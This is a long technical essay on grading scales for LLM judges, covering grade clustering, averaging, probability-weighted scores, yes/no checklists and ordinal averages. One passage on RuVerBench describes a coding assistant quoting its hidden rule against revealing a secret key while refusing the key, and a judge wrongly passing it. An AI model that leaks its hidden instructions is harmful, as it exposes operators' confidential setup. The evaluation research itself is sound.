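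Grades can also bunch across criteria. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 grade four qualities of a summary in a single response, its grades for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human graders. The second grade therefore added almost no information. Adding two five-band grades can produce nine different totals, but with grades this similar the judge would use little more than five of them.

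### Clustering in a chatbot test

Rao and Callison-Burch published the full distribution of Gemini-3-Flash's grades from the *Autorubric* chatbot test. Each of the four ordered criteria had four named levels, worth 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The table compares the judge's grades with the reference labels. The shares of tied pairs and the effective levels come from the formulas above.

| Criterion | Top level, reference | Top level, judge | Tied pairs, reference | Tied pairs, judge | Effective levels, judge |
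|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 19% | 61% | 26% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Helpfulness | 20% | 64% | 26% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Naturalness | 36% | 62% | 29% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Specificity | 31% | 68% | 26% | 50% | 2.0 |

The judge almost never used the level just below the top. Of the 28 conversations with the reference label "somewhat satisfied", it graded 27 "very satisfied" and one "somewhat dissatisfied". It also graded all 21 replies labelled "moderately specific" as "very specific". The reference labels are synthetic, so they may not match what people would have chosen, but a second round of labelling on half the conversations agreed with them fairly well on these criteria (weighted kappa 0.57 to 0.87).

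These errors hardly affect adjacent accuracy, the share of grades within one level of the reference, because it is very lenient on a four-level scale. A judge that graded every reply "mostly natural" would be within one level 91% of the time, compared with 93% for Gemini. For satisfaction, always choosing "somewhat satisfied" would score 80%, compared with 85% for Gemini. Adjacent accuracy therefore barely shows that Gemini was better than a constant grade, which is clear from its rank correlations.

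Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing coarser scales for rubrics like this one, although they didn't compare scales of different lengths. Merging the top two levels would remove many of the errors on paper but also create more ties. Rewriting the top level is probably a better first step.

### Where newer judges bunch

Some judges favour the top of the scale more than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Grades from gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B covered much of the range, while those from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10. The clustering was worse in the larger Qwen3 model, so choosing a larger judge doesn't necessarily reduce it.

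The ELLIPSE essay-grading task in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is closer to a five-band prompt, because its five levels have descriptions. Grades bunched near the bottom, and the decision model Jev most often gave level 2 to essays that people had put at level 3, 4 or 5. All the judges also graded better essays more strictly. Gemini's grades were 0.59 levels too low for the weakest group of essays and 1.09 too low for the strongest.

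In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve LLM judges graded 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, out of a maximum of 1,000 points. They compressed the scale from both ends, giving the weakest fifth an average of 62 points more than the human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. These gaps probably overstate the compression, because the strongest fifth, as ranked by human scores, includes some essays whose graders happened to be generous, and even a perfect judge would score those lower.

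### Averaging repeated grades

A team can get a finer score without writing more band descriptions by asking the judge for several grades and averaging them, or by reading the probability the judge assigns to each band. Both methods use the judge's uncertainty about which band to choose, which a single grade does not show.

Suppose that two answers have these chances of landing in each band:

| | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Most likely grade | Long-run average |
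|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.70 |

If the judge always gives its most likely grade, the answers tie. If it instead samples one grade per answer from these probabilities, A scores higher 45% of the time, B scores higher 13% of the time, and they tie 42% of the time. With ten sampled grades per answer, A has the higher average about 90% of the time.

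The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of grades:

uncertainty of the average = spread of single grades ÷ √(number of grades)

Each answer's grades have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the uncertainty in its average is about 0.07 with five grades, 0.05 with ten and 0.03 with twenty. Ten grades on a five-band scale can produce 41 different averages, but a difference of one step (0.025) means very little when the uncertainty is 0.05.

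Researchers already use this method. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), the researchers used a prompt that describes five levels, from 0 to 4, and ran it 20 times at a temperature of 1. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the gpt-oss judges graded each solution 64 times in a test of different prompts.

Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the news summaries in SummEval on several scales, and compared single grades with averages of ten grades. They measured agreement with human experts by Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how many pairs of summaries the judge puts in the same order as the experts do.

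| Scale | One grade | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" added | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5, in thirds of a point | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single grades, agreement rose from five levels to ten and fell again at 100. Averaging helped most on the five-point scale, which had the most room for improvement, and lowered agreement on the 1-to-10 scale. But the single grades used a temperature of 0 and the averages a temperature of 1, so the effect of averaging can't be separated from the effect of temperature. The result is also old, and the model would be an unlikely choice of judge today.

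The usual version of Kendall's tau rewards a judge for leaving difficult pairs tied. Seven answers form 21 pairs. If a judge orders 14 correctly and 2 wrongly, and ties the other 5, tau is 0.65. If finer scores then break three of the ties correctly and two wrongly, tau falls to 0.62, even though the judge gets more pairs right. This could explain some of the declines in the table, but not the improvement on the five-point scale, where ties should have favoured the single grades.

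### Weighting bands by their probabilities

If the bands have the labels 1 to 5, software can read the probabilities that the judge gives those five tokens before it writes one of them, and calculate the average directly:

weighted score = sum over all bands of (band value × probability of the band)

For answer A, the weighted score is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.80, while the most likely band gives 0.75. The average of repeated grades at a temperature of 1 would approach the weighted score after a very large number of grades, but the weighted score takes only one call.

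Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made the method known in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated a judge's grades, and that judges usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. To break the resulting ties, they weighted the scores by their probabilities. They could read these probabilities from GPT-3.5 but not from GPT-4, so they estimated GPT-4's by having it grade each text 20 times.

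On SummEval, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Kendall's tau hardly changed for GPT-3.5 and fell from 0.446 to 0.418 for GPT-4. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute this to the way tau treats ties.

AI-safety researchers also weight grades by their probability on much longer scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o grades each response from 0 to 100 on how well it adheres to human values. If GPT-4o gives the grade 30 a probability of 60% and the grade 40 a probability of 40%, the response scores 34.

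### The mean against the most likely grade

The most thorough comparison of the two scores is in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). It used pairs of chatbot responses in which people had already identified the better one. A judge earned one point for giving the better response a higher score and half a point for a tie. In the main experiment, the judge graded from 1 to 9 without descriptions of the levels. The table shows accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark when the judge graded one response at a time.

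| Judge | Explains first: most likely grade | Explains first: mean | Grade only: most likely grade | Grade only: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

The mean was better in every row. Across all settings, including prompts that showed the judge both responses, it was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Most of the advantage came from ties. When GPT-4o gave only a grade, its most likely grades tied for 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was higher for the better response in 72% of those. On pairs without a tie, the mean and the most likely grade were about equally accurate.

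Adding more levels didn't remove the ties. With 99 levels, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied for 20% of pairs, slightly more than with nine. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, which is still high for a scale that fine. The ties probably persist because the grades bunch on certain numbers. In one test with 99 levels, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the numbers immediately next to them.

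The longer scale didn't make the mean more accurate either. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and Llama's stayed at 79.3%. A long scale therefore seems unnecessary for a team that can read the probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't repeat this test with five levels, so going from nine levels to five might still reduce accuracy.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. The weighted score usually correlated better with human ratings than the most likely grade did. No scale was best overall, and each came first in at least one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. In a separate comparison of weighted scores, the average correlation was 0.149 with 1 to 5 and 0.181 with 1 to 10. Choosing the scale for each combination with a separate set of human ratings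 raised the average only slightly, to 0.187. Their standard prompts didn't describe the levels, and larger judges might behave differently.

Finer scores also conflict less often with direct comparisons of two answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-70B grade responses from 1 to 5 and also choose the better of two. The grades and the choices conflicted for 23.3% of pairs. With probability-weighted scores from a 100-point scale, converted back to the original range, the rate fell to 14.9%. Some of this improvement comes simply from having fewer ties, because a tie in the grades counted as a conflict whenever the direct comparison had a winner. Breaking those ties at random would resolve about half of these conflicts. The new method also changed the number of levels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

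If a report has to show a single band, rounding the mean to the nearest band may be better than choosing the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that, with nine levels and no explanation, rounding raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.2% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 75.0% for Llama. Both methods give 0.75 for answer A. But if a judge assigns probabilities of 35%, 25% and 40% to 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, the most likely band is 1.00, while the mean of 0.76 rounds to 0.75.

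### When reasoning comes before the grade

Weighted scores work less well when the judge explains its grade before giving it, which is the usual advice. Suppose a fact-checking judge writes that every main claim has support but one date does not. That explanation fits only the 0.75 band, so the judge gives that band a probability close to 100%. In another run, it might overlook the date and give the 1.00 band a probability close to 100%. The uncertainty shows up only in the difference between runs, not in either run's probabilities.

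Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this effect. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade probabilities, on a scale converted to 0–1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Across the four judges, removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 percentage points, but that of the most likely grade by only 1.4. Nearly all of the gain for the mean came from the three small models. GPT-4o's gain was just 0.6 points, a small benefit for giving up an explanation that people can check.

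*G-EVAL* reports a slight improvement from a different kind of reasoning, with GPT-4's Spearman correlation rising from 0.500 to 0.514. A model writes a list of general evaluation steps once for each criterion, and the judge receives the list in its prompt and returns only a score. The steps explain how to grade without committing the judge to a view of one particular answer, so the probabilities can stay spread out.

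A team that wants both explanations and finer scores can run the full prompt several times and average the grades. Each run produces its own explanation, so the average reflects the differences between them. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test this, and they used only short explanations. Models that reason at length before every answer may concentrate their probability on even fewer grades when they write the grade, which would make repeated runs more useful than weighting grades by probability.

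### Access, cost and errors that averaging leaves

Some model providers don't show token probabilities, and others show only some of them. OpenAI's interface gave Wang, Zhang and Choi the 20 most likely tokens. On the 99-level scale without explanations, the visible scores covered only 88 to 90% of GPT-4o's probability on average. A five-band scale with single-digit labels fits easily within the 20-token limit.

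Even with five bands, some probability can go to tokens that aren't grades, such as the first word of a sentence. The software should divide the weighted sum by the total probability of the five bands. Suppose answer A's bands receive 8%, 48% and 24%, and the other 20% goes to ordinary words. The unadjusted sum is 0.64, which makes the answer look much worse than it is. Dividing that by the bands' total probability, 0.80, gives the correct score, which is also 0.80.

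Repeated grading works with any model, but the temperature has to be above zero and every extra grade requires another call. A team with 1,000 answers and four criteria needs 4,000 calls to grade everything once and 80,000 to grade it 20 times. It can avoid most of the extra calls by repeating only the close cases, for example when two systems have nearly the same average.

Neither method corrects an error that the judge makes every time. If it never notices a certain kind of false claim, the average of a hundred grades will be wrong too. Adding other judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Liu, James and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of their six judges. With equally accurate judges, the remaining error is

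error of the average = error of one judge × √(correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ number of judges)

Six judges would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 10%, and an unlimited number by about 12%.

The probabilities also don't reliably predict how people would vote, so a 30% probability on the top band doesn't mean that three in ten people would choose it. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o grade 1,000 replies from HelpSteer2 on the dataset's five-level scales, using the guidelines written for the human raters. The spread of GPT-4o's probabilities had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.36 with the raters' disagreement about helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and almost no correlation with their disagreement about complexity and verbosity.

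A weighted score of 0.80 has no description of its own, so a developer can't use it to work out what to fix. It makes sense to store the chosen band and its explanation alongside the finer score, and to use the finer score to rank answers that would otherwise tie.

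## Replacing bands with yes/no criteria

Many practitioners would replace the graded scale with yes/no questions that the judge answers, and software then combines the answers into a score. A score of 0.75 means that a response passed three checks out of four, and anyone can see which one it failed.

### What practitioners recommend

*AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, gives the strictest advice. It recommends that every check return pass or fail, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose the middle of a scale to avoid hard decisions. Instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, a team can check for five expected facts separately and report how many the answer included.

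*F.A.Q on LLM judges* (2025), by the evaluation software company Evidently, is more moderate. It recommends "binary or a few clearly defined classes" and warns that on a numeric scale, very similar answers might get a 7 in one run and a 9 in another. One of its examples has three classes: fully correct, correct but incomplete, and contradictory. Five well-described bands are close to this advice. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends pass/fail labels for objective qualities, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, but prefers comparisons between two answers for subjective ones.

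These guides draw on experience rather than experiments, and one of the arguments is doubtful. According to hamel.dev, 1-to-5 ratings need larger samples than pass/fail checks to detect a difference, but this is true only if the ratings are much noisier than the check. If quality follows a bell curve, splitting it into pass and fail at the midpoint loses about 36% of the information about the average. A single pass/fail check would need about 57% more answers than the unsplit scores to detect the same small improvement.

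### Four checks in place of five bands

The five-band fact-checking rubric could become four yes/no questions, with each yes worth 0.25. Suppose a source reports that in a trial of 200 patients in Leeds, a drug appeared to lower blood pressure but did not prevent strokes. Answer A repeats all of this but says the drug prevented strokes. Answer B repeats everything correctly but adds that most of the patients were retired, which the source doesn't mention.

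| Check | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support every main claim? | No | Yes |
| Does the source support every minor detail? | Yes | No |
| Do all names, dates and numbers match the source? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the answer keep words of doubt, such as "appeared to"? | Yes | Yes |
| **Total from the checks** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Grade from the five bands** | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same five totals are still possible, and each lost point now has a stated reason. But the checks give equal weight to a false claim about strokes and a stray detail about retirement. The bands score Answer A lower because their descriptions rank main claims above minor details.

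Short answers can earn points for what they leave out. "The drug prevented strokes" contains no minor details, names or numbers and omits no hedges, so a literal judge could answer yes to the last three questions. An entirely false answer would then score 0.75, compared with 0.00 under the bands. A "not applicable" option fixes this if the software also excludes those questions from the maximum score. The questions also overlap. An answer that turns 200 patients into 2,000 fails the second and third questions, so it loses 0.50 for one error.

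A different set of questions reproduces the bands exactly by asking whether the source supports at least one claim, at least one main claim, every main claim, and every claim. Each question tests one of the four boundaries between bands. An answer with one supported and one unsupported main claim gets two yeses, or 0.50, as before. Software can also catch contradictions, such as when the judge says the source supports every main claim but no claim at all. However, the judge makes four decisions instead of one, and each can be wrong.

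### One verdict is too coarse

A single yes/no verdict on the whole answer loses a lot of information. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compared such verdicts with ratings. Three judges graded the same 15,406 chatbot answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats, using the same list of qualities each time. The table shows how often answers to a prompt tied for the top score, and how often the judge's top choice was also the best according to older GPT-4 scores.

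| Format | Tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Choosing at random would match GPT-4's top answer 36% of the time. Gondara and colleagues also trained small models on the answers that one judge selected in each format. Models trained on the accept/reject selections did worse than those trained on the 1-to-5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but usually by too little to rule out chance. Gondara and colleagues recommend either numeric scale over a single verdict.

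A long checklist avoids most of these ties because its answers can add up to many different totals. The evidence against using a single overall verdict therefore doesn't apply to checklist totals.

### CheckEval and a later test

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the additive approach with 12 judges, including GPT-4o and several open models. People wrote a few questions for each criterion, and GPT-4o added more and filtered out unsuitable ones. The final lists had 20 to 35 questions, such as whether a summary spells proper nouns correctly. A text's score was the share of questions answered yes. The researchers compared these checklists with ordinary ratings from *G-EVAL*'s prompts, at a temperature of zero.

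On SummEval's news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 with ratings to 0.48 with checklists. Agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose much more:

| Judges | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Ratings converted to pass/fail | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Three large open models | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Three small open models | 0.06 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.24 |

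The middle column shows that having only two options explains little of the gain across all 12 judges. Most of it must come from the questions or from how the researchers measured agreement. The checklist figures appear to compare individual yes/no answers, not total scores. If nearly every summary passes one question and nearly every summary fails another, judges who answer accordingly will have a high alpha, even if they can't tell good summaries from bad ones. The correlation with human judgments doesn't have this problem, and it improved less.

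The ratings were also a weak baseline. Lee, Kim and colleagues themselves suggest that neighbouring scores lacked clear distinctions, which band descriptions are supposed to supply. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how a checklist compares with five well-described bands.

They also tried giving the questions different weights, which they estimated from human ratings of a fifth of the summaries. This improved the rank correlation for only 2 of the 12 judges. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default when the questions are similarly important, as they probably were for qualities like fluency. This result doesn't justify giving a false main claim the same weight as a stray detail.

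A later test had less encouraging results. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of generating checklists with eight judges, using a checklist only when a judge's repeated grades of an answer disagreed. The checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 cases when judges compared two answers, but in none of 48 when they rated single answers from 1 to 5. The judges still chose an overall rating after answering the checklist, so the checklists supplemented the rating rather than replacing it.

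### Weights and question-specific criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for chatbot replies about health, uses yes/no criteria on a large scale. Physicians wrote them, according to *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), a paper on having language models write such criteria. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful behaviour, and the score is

score = points for all criteria the reply meets ÷ total of the positive points

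Suppose a reply can earn 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking when the symptoms began and 2 for plain language, and can lose 5 for recommending a dangerous dose. A reply that does all four gets (10 − 5) ÷ 10, or 0.50. A harmless reply that only urges emergency care also gets 0.50. Weights can make serious failures subtract more points, but a dangerous reply can still earn those points back by meeting other criteria.

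Yes/no criteria don't guarantee agreement either. *MeditronFO* (2026) used HealthBench's test set for judges, which has 29,511 yes/no decisions, each labelled by two to five physicians. It measured agreement by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each verdict and averages the results. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other's. The judge was as good as a physician by this measure, but the physicians often disagreed with each other.

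Judges also differ in strictness. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, on criteria written for a particular conversation, but stricter on the 34 broader criteria that many conversations share. A team that changes its judge therefore can't correct the scores by adding a constant. *MeditronFO* compares models only under the same judge.

How specific the criteria are also affects how well judges tell good replies from bad ones. Dhole had judges from the Qwen family score good and bad replies to HealthBench questions in four ways: with no rubric, with five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 more detailed criteria that many questions share, and with criteria specific to each question. Judges picked out the good reply most often with the question-specific criteria, and they did so more often with the shared detailed criteria than with no rubric.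 They often marked the broad criteria as satisfied by both replies, which produced many ties.

The test favoured specific criteria, though. Physicians wrote the good replies, while Dhole created the bad ones by telling a model to follow criteria from unrelated questions, so the bad replies were likely to miss what the actual question required. Real chatbots make subtler mistakes. The judge also answered yes or no in all three rubric conditions, so the experiment shows the value of specific wording but doesn't compare yes/no answers with bands.

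The same caution applies to *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions. Its grading originally used vague general dimensions. Replacing them with a fixed list of five to eight weighted criteria for each question raised the rank correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. Five bands with question-specific descriptions might also have produced much of that gain.

### How accurately judges answer single questions

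A total built from yes/no answers is only as reliable as those answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that measures how often judges get single criteria right. It has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion, one output and a human verdict. The outputs are long research reports and even longer records of AI coding agents at work. Judges are scored by balanced accuracy, which here gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

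Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on coding, at 89.4%. Human annotators scored about 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding against the final verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B was close to guessing on reports, at 51.6%. The criteria were fairly clear-cut, because Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original ones as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They also excluded criteria that called for subjective preferences or combined several conditions.

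Small error rates on individual checks affect a "pass all" rate more than an average score. The "pass all" rate, which is preferred on hamel.dev, counts an answer as good only if it passes every check. With 26 checks and an independent 5% chance of error on each, an answer that should pass them all would do so only 26% of the time (0.95²⁶), though its average score would still be about 0.95.

The judges' two main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, the criterion prohibited a coding assistant from revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to disclose a password-like key but quoted the hidden rule against disclosing it. The judge credited the refusal and passed the response.

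Three of the leading judges shared an average of only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding. This is more than chance would produce, but a second judge could still catch many of the first one's mistakes. Asking the same judge repeatedly also helped, and most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

Asking several questions in one call saves money but can make the judge less accurate. On the coding records, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten percentage points. On the research reports, the effect was small and mixed. *CheckEval* used much shorter texts, and its pilot found no noticeable difference between asking questions one at a time and asking them in groups.

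### Adding a middle answer

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges agreed with human experts less when partly met criteria had their own level. Three judges marked 2,593 expert-written criteria for research reports as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Their macro F1 with human experts was 0.53 to 0.57, and it rose to 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell systems apart.

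The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The two-level grades came from merging verdicts, so disagreements between "partially" and "not" no longer counted. Guessing also scores higher with fewer options, at about 0.50 for two equally common verdicts and 0.33 for three. Rescaling the averages so that guessing scores zero narrows the gap to about 0.46 for two levels and 0.32 for three. The three research systems ranked in the same order with two levels or three, but they were too few to show whether partial credit helps separate systems of similar quality.

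The wording of yes/no criteria also affects agreement. Adding short examples to the criteria raised the two-level agreement by 0.01 to 0.03, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 0.2.

### What bands can record

Bands are better suited than yes/no criteria to failures that vary in severity. The criterion "Does the answer state the correct dose?" gets the same "no" for a rounding error and a tenfold overdose. A developer can add a separate check for dangerous errors, and perhaps another for moderate ones, but together those checks form a severity scale.

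Yes/no criteria also handle partial success poorly. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that strict checks often gave uniformly low scores to chat replies that made poor use of the facts supplied, so the totals couldn't separate weak replies from very bad ones. Ratings worked better for these replies. They also expect yes/no checks to have trouble with long texts, where the first half may be coherent and the second half confused. A judge can use a middle band for that mixture, but has to ignore one half to answer yes or no.

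Some qualities are hard to divide into yes/no questions. *CheckEval*'s fluency questions followed the written definition, which emphasizes grammar and formatting, but human raters often cared more about whether a summary read well. A list of small faults can miss the overall impression, so a story can pass every check for plot, grammar and originality and still be dull.

Good yes/no criteria also take time to write. *ResearchRubrics* required more than 2,800 hours of human work for its 101 research questions, or over an hour per criterion. A team can instead reuse one five-band rubric for every answer. The extra work makes most sense for a fixed benchmark or recurring requirements.

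A team can also combine the two formats. In *HelloBench* (2024), a judge answers each yes/no question on a checklist with one of five scores from 0 to 1, so each item can earn partial credit. Evidently AI suggests failing any answer that fails a key check. For the drug trial, a team could reject every answer that contradicts the source on a main claim and grade the others with bands. Answer A would then fail, and Answer B would still get 0.75.

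## Averaging band grades and setting pass marks

Averaging band values gives equal weight to equal numerical steps. On the fact-checking scale, an answer gains 0.25 when one minor detail gains support (0 to 0.25), when the last unsupported main claim disappears (0.50 to 0.75), and when the last unsupported detail disappears (0.75 to 1). Most readers would care far more about the main claim. The band descriptions rank answers but don't establish how much better one band is than the next.

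### How new band values can reverse a ranking

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions. System A gets 0.50 on all ten, while system B gets 0.75 on six and 0 on four, so A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.45. A team that cares most about main claims might revalue the five bands as 0, 0.25, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The bands keep their order and every answer stays in its band, but A's average falls to 0.40 and B's rises to 0.48. The same reversal would occur with a thousand answers in the same proportions.

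The reason is easier to see if the average is written in terms of the boundaries between bands:

average = sum over the four upper bands of: step up to the band × share of answers at or above it

| Share of answers at or above | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| System B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

A leads B at the two lower boundaries but trails at the third, so the ranking depends on the size of the steps between bands. With the bottom band set to zero, A stays ahead only if the value of the 0.50 band is more than 60% of the value of the 0.75 band.

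If one system's share of answers at or above each band is at least as high as the other's, and higher for at least one band, its average is higher under any values that keep the bands in order. A system with 0.75 on six answers and 0.25 on four would beat B in this way. Changing the values without reordering the bands doesn't affect these shares, the median band (0.50 for A and 0.75 for B) or the question-by-question comparison, in which B wins six times and A four. These results don't prove that B is better, because the measures ignore how bad its four failures are. Changing the values can change the size of a lead, as well as Pearson's correlation, weighted kappa and the ICC, which all use the distances between bands.

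Researchers have argued about averaging ordered categories for nearly a century, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on human–computer interaction that opposes the practice. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) gives the example of paper-review scales, where the steps from "strong accept" to "strong reject" needn't be equal. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), by contrast, reports averages and cites a 2010 defence of such methods, which claimed there was "no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". That claim is too strong, as systems A and B show, but averages are usually harmless when two systems' grades have a similar spread and one set is simply higher.

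Even with equally spaced bands, a rating hides differences within a level, which can reverse a comparison between systems, as *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out. Suppose one system's answers all have a true quality of 0.62, while half of another's have 0.38 and half 0.63. Rounding each answer to the nearest band (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) gives the first system an average of 0.50 and the second 0.625, although their true averages are 0.62 and 0.505. Probability-weighted scores can recover some of the lost detail.

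A statistical model can estimate the spacing from the grades. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend one in which

log odds of a band over the band below = system's ability − question's difficulty − judge's severity − threshold for the band

The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, and the severity term keeps a strict judge from making a system look weak. However, a threshold measures how hard a band is to reach, which may have little to do with how much a user values it. The team still has to decide how bad a false main claim is. It can at least recalculate its averages with two or three plausible sets of band values and see whether the ranking changes.

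### The mean, the distribution and the share above a band

*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) summarizes the same grades in several ways, and the summaries conflict. In its benchmark, models use a supporting document to revise a clinical trial's eligibility criteria, which determine who may take part. GPT-4o compares each revision with the one the trial adopted and returns a grade from 0 to 4 and a separate verdict of correct or incorrect. A grade of 3 means good correspondence with minor differences, and 4 means essentially identical. The table shows five of the fifteen set-ups, each tested on 3,116 cases.

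| Model | Mean grade ÷ 4 | Graded 3 or 4 | Graded 4 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.754 | 77.0% | 27.8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.745 | 75.3% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.691 | 61.6% | 37.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 | 66.5% | 5.8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 60.8% | 34.6% | 35% |

GPT-4o has a higher mean grade than Llama and a larger share of revisions graded 3 or 4, but Llama produces many more revisions that need no changes. If a grade of 3 were worth less than about 0.52, with the lower grades evenly spaced beneath it, Llama would have the higher mean. A value that low is plausible for a clinical trial, where a small difference in wording can decide whether a patient is eligible.

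GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B have similar means, but Qwen3 gets the top grade six times as often and also falls below 3 more often. The means alone don't show this. The share at or above one band answers a practical question, such as how many revisions are usable after light editing, but it doesn't show how grades are distributed on either side of that cutoff. It therefore makes sense to publish the share in every band, from which readers can calculate the other figures, and to give the mean together with the band values used to calculate it.

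The separate verdict is less useful. The share of revisions that the judge called correct is within five percentage points of the share it graded 4, so it seems to have applied a very strict pass mark of its own. Ten experts graded 160 cases, and their agreement with the judge was 0.694 on the grades (weighted kappa) but only 0.292 on the verdicts (ordinary kappa). Ro and Abbasi-Asl attribute the gap to the information that a yes/no verdict discards. Weighted kappa also gives credit for near misses, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The gap may also exist because the experts used a different pass mark from the judge. A team that needs a verdict can avoid that problem by calculating it from the grade, for instance by counting 3 and above as correct.

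### Letting the worst criterion decide

Averaging grades across several criteria, like using a weighted checklist, lets a good grade on one criterion make up for a bad grade on another. This makes little sense when, for example, a simplified sentence is short and fluent but wrong.

Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025), in *DETECT*, use a rule against such compensation when they grade simplified German sentences. They started from an older rubric, LENS, which combines simplicity, preservation of meaning and fluency in a single grade of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. They split it into three criteria and kept a description at each of the five levels, but let the judge give any score from 0 to 100. The total is then

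- the lowest of the three scores, if that is below 25
- otherwise, 0.4 × meaning + 0.4 × simplicity + 0.2 × fluency

Fluency has half the weight of meaning or simplicity because it fails less often. A sentence that scores 20 for meaning, 90 for simplicity and 100 for fluency would have a weighted average of 64, but the rule lowers its grade to 20.

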